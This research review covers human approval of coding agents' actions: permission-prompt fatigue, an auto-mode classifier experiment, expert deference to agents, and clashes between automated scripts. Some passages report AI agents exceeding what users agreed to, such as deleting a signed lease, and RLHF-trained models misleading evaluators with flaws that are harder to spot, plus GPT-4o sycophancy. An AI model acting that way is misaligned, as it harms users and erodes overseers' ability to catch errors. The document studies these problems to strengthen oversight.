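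Older security prompts had similar problems. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which few people paid attention to the permission screens that appeared when they installed an app, and people tended to accept consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. How well a warning worked also depended strongly on its design. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) cites findings that people get worse at monitoring the longer they do it and respond less to an alarm after repeated false alarms. In studies of visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, people also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. A user approving an agent's actions faces long monitoring, repeated false alarms and rare targets all at once.

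### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans would start in auto mode, in which a permission classifier decides on most risky actions instead of the user. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

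The testers caught the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked it in 937 (89%). Both stopped 137 commands, the classifier alone stopped 800, the testers alone stopped 6, and neither stopped 110. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the number stopped only from 937 to 943. The testers were also less likely to catch a command the classifier missed (5%) than one it blocked (about 15%).

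The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through them fastest from the start.

Tiredness during the session also can't explain most of the misses, because testers let through about five in six dangerous commands even at the beginning. They may have brought the habit from earlier work, failed to understand the command, or not cared what happened to a machine that wasn't theirs. On these figures, shorter sessions or more breaks would raise the catch rate to about 17% at best.

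### How far the experiment can be trusted

Anthropic sells the product and published the results in an article announcing the new default. It also reports there that auto mode users at companies that have adopted it produce about 25% more pull requests, so it has a commercial reason to prefer fewer prompts. An outside vendor recorded the decisions, and with over a thousand testers, the 13.6% is unlikely to be off by more than about two percentage points through chance alone. A replication by researchers who don't sell a coding agent would still be valuable.

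In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (also the title of Anthropic's post), the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts do not produce safe behaviour. He points out that auto mode still misses 11% of the dangerous commands and asks for more independent confirmation, mainly of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks hidden in the text an agent reads. The participants are "paid developers" in the caption of a chart he reproduces, but professional testers in Anthropic's text. The difference matters because a person who can't read a shell command may approve it without being tired or careless.

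The testers had no work of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than a developer whose project is at risk. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The 13.6% is therefore best read as the catch rate of paid testers in a test environment, and the rate among developers working on their own projects could be higher or lower.

Anthropic reports no false rejection rate for either side of the experiment. A reviewer who rejected every request would have caught all 1,053 commands, so the catch rate alone can't show who reviews better. Earlier tests make it unlikely that the classifier refused everything. Anthropic reported in March that an earlier version blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by its employees. That version also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted.

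Those real cases were harder than a clearly dangerous command because they depended on what the user had agreed to, as when the downloads script deleted the signed lease. In March, Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. In its August article, the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

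### Why a high approval rate proves little

Alongside the experiment, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts for individual actions in ordinary use, up from the 93% it reported in March. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through prompts reflexively, although it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

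That acknowledgement weakens the argument considerably. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous. A perfect reviewer stops those 5 and approves the other 995, an approval rate of 99.5%. Someone who approves everything has a rate of 100%, only half a percentage point higher. With *p*, *d* and *f* again standing for the share of dangerous prompts, the catch rate and the false rejection rate, the approval rate is

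1 − *p·d* − (1 − *p*)·*f*.

When *p* is 0.005, raising the catch rate from 0 to 1 lowers the approval rate by only 0.005. Nearly all the variation in that rate comes from how often people reject safe prompts.

| Reviewer of 1,000 prompts, 5 of them dangerous | Dangerous prompts stopped | Safe prompts rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 5 | 0 | 99.5% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |
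| Catches every danger, also rejects some safe prompts | 5 | 25 | 97% |
| Misses every danger, rejects other prompts | 0 | 30 | 97% |

The last two reviewers have the same approval rate as Claude Code's users, but one catches every dangerous prompt and the other catches none. Researchers can tell them apart only by using prompts they already know to be dangerous, as the experiment with the testers did. Few such measurements exist. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) argues that companies should measure how reliably their human reviewers catch problems in AI agents' work. It reports that nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what AI monitors flag.

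The rise from 93% to 97% is equally hard to interpret. Users may have become less attentive, Claude may have proposed fewer actions they disliked, or the most critical users may have switched to another permission mode.

The difference between plans and individual actions is more informative, because it shows that users don't accept everything Claude proposes. It doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully, though. A plan contains many choices that a user might want to change, and once the user has accepted it, most of the actions that follow should be acceptable too.

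### Turning the prompts off

Many users avoid the decision. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts bypassed, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance. For 5%, the rule covered every command. Another 43% had allowed a program such as Python to run with any input, which in practice permits almost anything.

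These settings show more directly than the approval rate that people find the prompts burdensome. Zhong and colleagues explain that users who switch to automatic approval accept the risk because the alternative is to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Some may be acting sensibly, for example if they run the agent in a sandbox that holds nothing valuable. But even an attentive user who bypasses the prompts catches nothing at that approval step.

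Anthropic also compared real sessions under manual approval and auto mode. From May to June 2026, it took sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged, from accounts that allowed such use of their data. A model then scored each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

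This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and those working on critical systems may have preferred manual approval. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If monitoring flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, and manual approval would look slightly safer. These flagging rates are invented, but without the real ones the comparison can't show which mode leads to less harm overall.

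The grading may also favour auto mode. In March, Anthropic found that when its classifier let a dangerous action through, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. The grading model also had to judge what the user had asked for. If it makes the same mistake, it will count some of the classifier's failures as harm that the user requested.

### When dangerous requests are common

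People catch more unwanted actions in studies where such actions are frequent. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers review an agent's requests, half of which were malicious, through one of four interfaces. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The table covers the volunteers in the first study who saw an ordinary approval prompt and the group in Yan's study that had to approve every action.

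| Study | Share of requests that were unwanted | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Anthropic | 1 per session | 13.6% | Not reported |

The rarity of dangerous requests is only one possible reason for the low figure in Anthropic's experiment. Anthropic's testers were also trying to get coding work done, while the volunteers in the first study only had to judge requests. Hossain and colleagues still warn that their even split is unlike real use, and that habituation becomes the dominant risk when violations are rare. Their catch rate probably overstates how well people would do at work.

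Both studies also show that people approve unwanted actions for reasons other than habit. When Hossain and colleagues gave reviewers the agent's history, the user's original restriction and a statement of the combined effect, unsafe approvals fell from 55.0% to 24.2%, although approvals of harmless requests fell too, from 91.7% to 85.8%. Some reviewers who saw the ordinary prompt had evidently lacked information. In Yan's study, 30 of the 34 people who had to approve each action by hand let the assistant call the airport, which they had not asked it to do, but only 7 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. They were paying some attention to what each action would do, and many may have thought the call was useful.

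### Reviewers who become more lenient

To see habits form, researchers have to follow the same people over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by coding agents on GitHub. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

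Better code could produce the same figures, but Yu and colleagues offer two arguments against this. First, a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, although the agents should have improved over time. Second, in the same projects, approval of pull requests written by people fell during the first half of 2025 while approval of agents' work rose, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The second argument does not rule out better code, because better code from agents would also raise approval only for their work. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality and acknowledge that the reviewers may have been right to approve more.

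*Beyond Lexical Metrics*, a second study of code review, found a similar change in behaviour but did not find the decline in the language of reviews that its researchers had expected. Both studies concern finished pull requests, which reviewers usually have more time to read than an approval prompt that keeps the agent waiting.

Developers who review code carefully do not reliably review such prompts carefully. In the survey of coding-agent users by Wu and colleagues, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all generated code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to often approve some type of action without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who knew of none). This difference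 remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear more about incidents and face more prompts.

### How practitioners say they decide

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then used the answers to write a survey that 115 others completed. Of these, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

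Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Many look for particular details, with 31.8% checking which file the request names and 25.2% focusing on the command or title. One interviewee found reading and approving each request exhausting. Another complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of working faster.

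The practitioners said they adjust their scrutiny to the risk. Three-quarters said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely, and 63.6% said they do the same for unexpected requests. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to let an agent read than to grant other kinds of access, and most were more willing to approve an action in an isolated environment or when its reach was clearly limited. They were more reluctant when a request did not fit the task. Most said they would never grant access to sensitive data (61.7%) or full administrator rights (56.1%).

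This is a better use of limited attention than reading everything with equal care or reading nothing. But it works only if the user notices unusual requests, and the command that runs `clear-downloads.sh` looks the same after the agent has changed the script.

Familiarity was also the main reason people gave for paying less attention. A third of the survey respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing similar requests repeatedly, and said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". An interviewee who often approved requests without much thought said this was because they were in a rush to deliver something.

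Salerno and colleagues asked people about their decisions but did not observe them. In answer to another question, 70.1% of respondents said they pay close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with the 47.7% who said they read requests carefully. Both figures are far above the 13.6% of testers who caught the dangerous command, though the groups and questions differ too much for a direct comparison. The respondents were volunteers, many from online communities about software and AI, and people with strong views on permissions may have been more likely to take part. Their answers are better evidence of what affects attention than of how attentive people are.

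### Approvals as evidence of what the user wants

A harness could reduce the number of prompts by learning from earlier answers. If a user has approved the same kind of request 20 times, it might start approving such requests automatically. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect habit, tiredness or a deadline. The user may never have considered whether the permission should last.

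The catch rate determines how much an approval reveals. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the user would want an action if they thought about it, and that they always approve the actions they want. If they also approve 86.4% of the actions they don't want, as the testers did with dangerous commands, an approval raises the probability that they want the action to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.864) = 54%.

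If the user catches 80% of unwanted actions, the same approval raises the probability that the action is wanted to 83%. Twenty approvals from habit still aren't strong evidence, because a user who didn't read the first request probably didn't read the other nineteen.

In Yan's study, some approvals contradicted participants' stated preferences. Before the simulated day, participants said whether the assistant should carry out certain actions automatically, ask first or never do them. One group then set general rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and mostly chose "ask". When the assistant later asked this group about actions beyond its task that they had marked "never", they approved 24 of 56. Some may have changed their minds once they saw the details, and nothing they owned was at stake. Even so, software that learned from those 24 approvals would have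 granted permissions that people had ruled out shortly before. Participants reported feeling in control whichever way the study handled permissions.

Refusals can be ambiguous too. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a user who refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued in another way. The user could not tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had meant to set. A user who refuses to let an agent open a password file may object only to that command or to any method that needs the password. Salerno and colleagues recommend that the prompt let users say which they mean.

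## Flaws that a careful user still misses

A user can read every prompt, avoid approving out of habit, and still approve something that doesn't work. They may lack the knowledge to recognise the fault, or the agent may have written more code than they can take in. The fault may appear only at the end of a month. Training that rewards a model for pleasing the people who judge its answers can also make its mistakes harder to see.

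### Faults that take knowledge to see

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), Ma, Koedinger and colleagues gave 20 professionals at a large technology company the same coding agent and the same task. Five were data scientists, and the others were software engineers, product managers and designers. The participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, but the data had no record of who had left. The task description stated that this information was missing.

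An agent that receives this task without further guidance tends to invent a label for "left the company" from the same measurements it then uses to make predictions. For example, it might mark everyone who attends few meetings as having left. A model that uses the number of meetings will then "predict" departures almost perfectly without having learned anything about them. This mistake is called label leakage, and in Ma and colleagues' trials of the task it produced a meaningless accuracy of about 90% or more.

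Fifteen participants produced a trained model. Eleven of the models had label leakage, and none of the people who submitted them noticed, although four were classed as experts based on their self-reported data-science experience. Close reading didn't help those who lacked the background. One designer tried to read the agent's output line by line, and another said she "cannot really pick out issues, but I will keep reading". Both produced work that scored 38% for validity. Two other participants had the agent check its own work, and both submitted complete notebooks without noticing the leakage.

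The participants reviewed the agent's work in different ways:

| Type of review | Participants | Average completeness | Average validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked over the surface | 9 | 79% | 52% |
| Asked the agent questions | 6 | 46% | 53% |
| Challenged and redirected the agent | 4 | 16% | 62% |

All four people who challenged the agent were experts. Experts often scrutinized the work instead of finishing it. Only two of the eight experts finished a working analysis with example results, compared with six of the twelve novices.

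Ma and colleagues conclude that participants who delegated more completed more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The link with completion has reasonable support, since participants who stayed more involved had less complete notebooks (a rank correlation of −0.59), though they understood them better afterwards (0.73). The evidence on validity is much weaker. Experts averaged 59% and novices 50%, a small gap in a small sample. The graders also skipped the questions about the model when a participant hadn't trained one, so participants who finished less had fewer chances to produce something invalid.

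Experts scored 51% on average when tested on their understanding of their own analysis, compared with 22% for novices, but three of the eight experts scored zero after leaving most of the work to the agent. Time pressure may explain some of the low scores, because the company had originally given job applicants several days for the same task.

Participants also reviewed a flawed analysis without any AI. Most caught errors that were obvious from the text, and 70% objected to a step that wrongly left some people out. But none noticed that the text interpreted a correlation of practically zero (−0.005) as a negative one. To catch that, they had to compare the claim with the evidence for it. A user who reads an agent's summary attentively can miss a false claim in the same way.

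Spotting a flaw often requires knowledge of the task, which need not include programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but knows which rules a Python script for reconciling accounts must follow. The accountant catches a case that the script mishandles at the month-end close. A professional programmer could read the same script and miss the error.

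The analysis covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude rated how much each user seemed to know about the task and judged whether the session had succeeded. "Verified" success also required firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit confirmation. After adjusting for the kind of work and its estimated value, Anthropic found verified success in 15% of sessions with novices and in 28% to 33% of sessions with users rated intermediate or higher. Most of the gain came with a working knowledge of the subject. Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs had verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

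These figures are better evidence about task completion than about missed flaws, because a session can count as a verified success if the user confirms that a faulty script works. Claude also based its expertise ratings partly on whether the user tended to correct the agent or the agent tended to correct the user, so a session that went badly could make its user look less expert. The comparison still suggests that a user with no understanding of the subject is poorly placed to direct the agent, let alone approve its work unaided.

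Programming experience matters when the danger is in the code itself. When Anthropic (2025) interviewed its own staff, a security engineer described a solution from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way". It resembled something a talented junior engineer might propose, and only someone with experience would have recognised the problem.

### Decisions that the agent makes for the expert

Sometimes a proposal contains no error but settles a question the user should have considered. For example, an agent that writes a script to file invoices by month has to use either the date of issue or the date of payment. Both are reasonable, and the user may approve one without realising there was a choice.

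In October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested how far experts make such choices themselves. Fifty analysts experienced in inferring cause and effect from data spent about an hour using Claude Code to estimate whether an advice programme helped the farms of a fictional cooperative and to recommend what to do with the programme. They had to make four decisions, such as how to measure productivity and which farms to include, each with two defensible options. A coin flip for each decision determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly for that option and to give way if the data clearly contradicted it.

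The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when 50% would have meant no influence. The rate for individual decisions ranged from 81% for which farms to include to 92% for the measure of productivity, according to the Ukrainian news site Obozrevatel. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that even analysts who had already expressed a preference changed it in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6% when the agent agreed with them.

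The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that 54% of analysts recommended expanding the programme when the agent favoured expansion and 36% when it didn't, but the main statistical test of the agent's effect on the recommendation was not significant (*p* = .069). However, the earlier decisions shaped the numbers on which analysts based their recommendations. In an exploratory analysis, the options assigned to the agent were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer.

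Afterwards, 77% of analysts repeated the agent's arguments when they explained their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Asking users to explain why they approve a proposal is therefore a weak check on whether they have thought about it independently.

Because both options were defensible, the trial shows that the analysts deferred, but not how many errors they would have missed. TecnoAndroid also objects that following a sound argument doesn't mean giving up one's judgement, which is fair for any single decision. But across the trial, analysts assigned opposite sets of arguments mostly agreed with whatever they heard. If each had weighed both sides, the coin flip that decided which arguments they heard should have mattered much less.

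The researchers had strengthened the agent's preferences to measure their effect, so ordinary agents may have less influence. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. The agent may also have prevented some errors. Three of the 50 analysts who used it made serious methodological mistakes, compared with six of the 11 who chose to work without AI. But those 11 were less experienced on average, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

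Experts in other fields have also been swayed without recognising it. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which researchers showed estate agents property listings with altered prices. The prices influenced the estate agents as much as they influenced students, but most of the estate agents denied it. Users of coding agents can respond by having the harness list the choices in a proposal and give the best argument for each alternative, since analysts who heard only one side usually sided with it.

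### More code than the user can understand

Knowing the subject helps only if the user can find the relevant part of the program. One expert in Ma and colleagues' study handed the task to three subagents, didn't look at their intermediate work, and ran out of time before he could review the result. "I don't verify thousands of lines of code", he said. Another participant could follow the agent's work in small steps but not when it generated a lot of code at once.

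More capable users have more output to review. In Anthropic's analysis, each prompt from an expert led to about 3,200 words of output, compared with about 600 for a novice.

Reading code is also a poor substitute for writing it. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a website for a variant of noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model.

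The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but did much worse on 12 questions about their own code. All the students then had to add features with only the chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent did little better on this task, although they started from more complete websites. Among students whose first websites were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

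Students who accepted the agent's changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 66% for those who accepted all the files together and 62% for those who let changes through by simply sending another prompt. Even the file-by-file group scored below the average for chatbot users. Students understood their final code better when it was shorter or had fewer comments. These comparisons involve small numbers of students, and those who reviewed each file already knew more about web programming.

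The experiment measured how well students understood their code, not how many flaws they let through. For some questions, students had to recall which functions were in their code, which a reviewer could simply look up on screen. Students who used the agent did not do clearly worse on questions about how the website would behave after a given change, and these questions are the closest to the prediction a reviewer has to make. The study is therefore good evidence that people learn less about code they only review, but weaker evidence about how many faulty proposals they would approve.

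### Faults that wait for the right day

The accountant's script could run perfectly from the 2nd to the 25th of the month. A user who tried it on each of those days would have 24 good results and no evidence about how it behaves when the books are closed. Running it another 24 times on similar days would add almost nothing.

For faults that appear at random, a trial's chance of missing them is easy to calculate. If a fault affects a share *q* of runs, the probability that *n* trial runs all look fine is

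(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

A fault that affects one run in 100 has an 82% chance of staying hidden through 20 runs. The user would need 299 runs to reduce that chance below 5%, and few people would test a personal script that many times. More runs don't help if the fault depends on a date, such as month-end, or an unusual customer that the trial never includes. Reading the code can reveal such a fault before it does harm, but only if the reader knows how that date or customer differs from the usual case.

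### Answers trained to win approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developers train the language model to produce answers that score well. This works as long as people can recognise a good answer.

Training can raise the share of answers that people approve by making more answers correct or by making wrong ones harder to catch. Suppose half the answers are correct, and people catch 60% of the wrong ones and reject 10% of the correct ones. They then approve 65% of all answers. To reach 75%, the model could raise its share of correct answers from 50% to 70%. It could also get the same reward by staying wrong half the time but making mistakes that people catch only 40% of the time.

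In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge answers to questions about long texts and solutions to programming problems, and compared models before and after training with human feedback. The training made the answers more convincing without making them more correct. People accepted wrong answers more often, by 24.1 percentage points for the questions about texts and 18.3 points for the programs.

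After training, the model wrote some faulty programs that passed every test the evaluators came up with. Its code was also harder to read and had fewer of the common errors that people look for. An evaluator who did everything right in the time available, reading the code and trying several inputs, could still approve a program that failed on other inputs, even if no one intended this to happen.

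Current agents far outperform these small models, and the evaluators had only minutes for each answer. The mechanism has since appeared in a widely used product, though not in code generation. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too agreeable, and later said that a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

In Ma and colleagues' study, experienced people accepted a convincing mistake from a much stronger coding agent. The AI model that drafted the study's grades also sometimes missed the label leakage, and human graders had to correct its grades. But Ma and colleagues didn't compare agents with different training, so the task itself, rather than the agent's training, may have led to the mistake. The 2024 experiment is more direct evidence that training for approval can lower the rate at which people catch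 mistakes.

If developers train an agent on the proposals that users accept, a higher approval rate afterwards may reflect better-hidden flaws as well as better proposals.

### When trying the behaviour is enough

One could argue that users don't need to understand code because they can judge what it does, just as people drive cars without being able to inspect the engine software. Some students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment said they saw no need to review the changes to their websites when they could look at the page. For a simple game, they were largely right, because a player can see whether the turns alternate and whether the game announces the winner.

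The reply fails in the case of the label leakage. Participants did look at the result, but the leakage had produced a high accuracy figure that looked like evidence of success. They couldn't have discovered the problem by using the model for another week, because the data contained no actual departures to compare with its predictions.

Whether trying a behaviour is enough depends on how visible its effects are, how often the important situations arise, and whether the user can reverse the damage. Suppose a fault occurs in a share *q* of runs and does harm *L* each time, and the user notices it with probability *v* whenever it occurs. On average, the user will notice it after 1/(*qv*) runs, and by then it will have done harm of

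*L*/*v*.

If a nightly script goes wrong at every month-end and the user notices half the time, it will spoil about two month-ends before they find out. A visible fault has a high *v*, and a reversible one has a low *L*. A frequent fault does no less harm than a rare one before the user notices it, but it is more likely to appear during the trial, when the harness can still restore everything. If nobody can see the fault, *v* is zero and no trial will reveal it, however long.

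| Behaviour | Are wrong results visible? | Does a short trial cover the important cases? | Can the user reverse the harm? | Is trying it enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reset button in a browser game | Yes, immediately | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moving old downloads to a holding folder | Yes, in a list of moved files | On most nights, but not after a long holiday | Yes, with a record of each move | Yes, if the user checks the list and keeps the records |
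| Sending customers a weekly email | Yes, but perhaps only after it has gone out | Usually | No | Only if the trial holds back the emails |
| Reconciling accounts | Often not, because a wrong total can look plausible | Not at month-end | Only until someone acts on the figures | No |
| Predicting which employees will leave | No | No | Not after managers have acted on the predictions | No |

Engineers at Anthropic told the company that they prefer to delegate work to Claude that is easy to verify, or throwaway code whose quality isn't critical.

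Users can sometimes change a behaviour so that trying it is enough to judge it. Moving files instead of deleting them makes a mistake reversible. The accountant can run the reconciliation script on last December's records, which include the rare case, and find a wrong total by comparing the output with the accounts a person closed at the time. Users would likewise need to check the employee model's output against real records of who left, because they can't tell from the output alone whether the model works.

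## Behaviours kept for reuse

A user who commits a behaviour has seen one version of it work on one computer, alongside the other behaviours they had at the time. The behaviour then runs unattended, while the code and its surroundings may change. The agent may revise the code, another behaviour may start to call it, or a supplier may rename its files. The user may also commit a new behaviour that works in the same folder, which can cause the old one to do harm even though its code is unchanged.

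### Two correct behaviours that clash

At 2 a.m. every night, the downloads script moves files unopened for 30 days, except PDFs, to the holding folder. In June, the user commits a second behaviour, which saves invoices from email into the downloads folder and files them with the accounts at 9 a.m. on the first of each month. One supplier sends its invoices as spreadsheets, so the exception for PDFs doesn't stop the script from moving them.

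1. At 10 a.m. on 1 July, an hour after the monthly filing, an invoice arrives from this supplier and the second behaviour saves it.
2. Nobody opens the invoice. At 2 a.m. on 31 July it is 29 days and 16 hours old, and the nightly script leaves it alone.
3. At 2 a.m. on 1 August it is 30 days and 16 hours old, and the script moves it to the holding folder.
4. At 9 a.m. the second behaviour files every invoice it finds. It gives no error message, because nothing in its code tells it how many invoices to expect.

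Both programs did exactly what the user had approved. The clash affects only invoices that arrive just after the filing in a 31-day month, so testing the two programs together throughout June would not have revealed it.

The user might then decide that the folder is still too full and have the agent shorten the limit from 30 days to 14. The diff would show one changed number, and the new version would treat old downloads as the user wants. By the morning of 1 August, however, it would have moved every spreadsheet invoice that arrived before 18 July, a cutoff that covers more than half the month. Giving the invoices their own folder would prevent both problems.

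### Counting the pairs

A collection of *n* behaviours contains

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

pairs that could clash. Ten behaviours give 45 pairs and 100 give 4,950. At two minutes a pair, checking all 4,950 would take 165 hours, and the next behaviour the user commits would add another 100 pairs.

Suppose that one pair of behaviours in a thousand clashes (an invented figure) and that the clashes are independent. The chance of at least one clash is then about 4% among 10 behaviours and over 99% among 100. Reviewing each behaviour perfectly would not lower these chances, because two programs can clash even if neither has a fault. Nobody has approved the collection as a whole, because the user approved the behaviours one at a time. Some clashes occur only when three behaviours are combined, and 100 behaviours contain 161,700 groups of three.

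Most pairs of behaviours have nothing in common, so only a fraction of them need checking. If 100 behaviours fall into 20 groups of five, and only those within a group share a folder or a device, 200 pairs are left to check. To find these groups, the harness needs information on what each program reads and changes. Recording a trial run helps, but the recording covers only what the program touched during that run.

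### What smart homes reveal about combined rules

Smart-home researchers encountered this problem before code-generating agents existed. Many home systems let people write trigger-action rules, such as "if the temperature drops below 18 degrees, turn on the heater". *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* (2018) describes a user who turns on the television remotely before getting home. This triggers another of their rules, which opens the window, and a burglar could climb in before the user arrives. The paper calls this combination a covert rule because it acts as a rule that nobody wrote. A rule can also trigger another that undoes its effect, or two rules can keep triggering each other with opposite actions.

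People seem willing to adopt rules that combine in this way. *SAFECHAIN* (2019) mixed chaining rules with ordinary ones from IFTTT, a popular rule service, and collected 79 valid responses about which ones people would use. The chaining rules appealed less to individuals, but a group of three or more was still likely to use all of them between its members. In a shared home, the two halves of a covert rule may therefore come from different people, neither of whom approved the combination. Participants only said what they would do, so the study doesn't measure how often such chains occur in real homes.

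For *TAPFixer* (2024), 23 people wrote rules for an imaginary home. They produced 394 rules, about 17 each, in an average of 28 minutes. Seventeen rules make 136 pairs. The most common type of flaw that the automatic checker found included clashes among the window, the air conditioner, the heater and the electric blanket. Participants rarely limited a rule with an extra condition or a delay, although about three-quarters were familiar with home automation rules and half had professional experience in computer science.

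*How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* sorts errors in trigger-action rules into ten classes, which concern control flow, timing and mistaken expectations. *Automation Configuration in Smart Home Systems* (2024) objects that this classification comes from reasoning about the programming model, and builds a finer one from errors in real configurations. One source of confusion is the difference between a state and an event. Huang and Cakmak say in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming* that earlier work neglected this difference. "It is raining" is a lasting state, while "it starts to rain" is a momentary event. A rule that closes the window when it starts to rain will not close a window that someone opens ten minutes later.

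Programming experience isn't enough to prevent these errors. *Toward user-centric feature composition for the Internet of Things* (2015) reports that even experienced programmers find sets of trigger-action rules hard to reason about, because the rules are independent and have no overall structure. It recommends grouping related rules into one module with explicit states. For the downloads folder, that would mean a single program that decides what happens to each file, so the user could see the filing date and the age limit side by side.

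Software can also check the whole set. *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Rofarello, 2019) describes EUDebug, a tool that highlights problems the rules may cause together and lets the user simulate them step by step. In a small, exploratory study with 15 people, it helped participants find and understand problems that are hard to discover on existing platforms. Palekar (2019) points out that all such tools are limited because logic alone can reveal only some errors, such as certain contradictions. A rule that posts photos to Facebook, for example, is wrong only if the user didn't intend it. AI rule builders are likely to add errors that logic can't reveal because, according to *FARM* (2026), they often turn vague requests into valid rules that miss the user's goal.

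### How agents fill a library, and who checks it

The closest thing agents have to a collection of committed behaviours is a skill library like Voyager's. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveys 124 papers on libraries that change over time. In the fullest version of the process, an agent collects evidence from its work and proposes a new skill or a correction to an old one. A test, a trial run or a second model checks the proposal before it enters the library, and later maintenance repairs, merges or removes entries. Users can also install skills from strangers, but these may be malicious. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign that placed nearly 1,200 malicious skills in a large marketplace to steal passwords and cryptocurrency.

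*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of skill authors. It tested agents in 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, each with an automatic pass-or-fail check. Skills selected by experts raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. On three of the combinations, the agent also had to write its own skills before starting.

| Agent and model | Change with expert-selected skills | Change with the agent's own skills |
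|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

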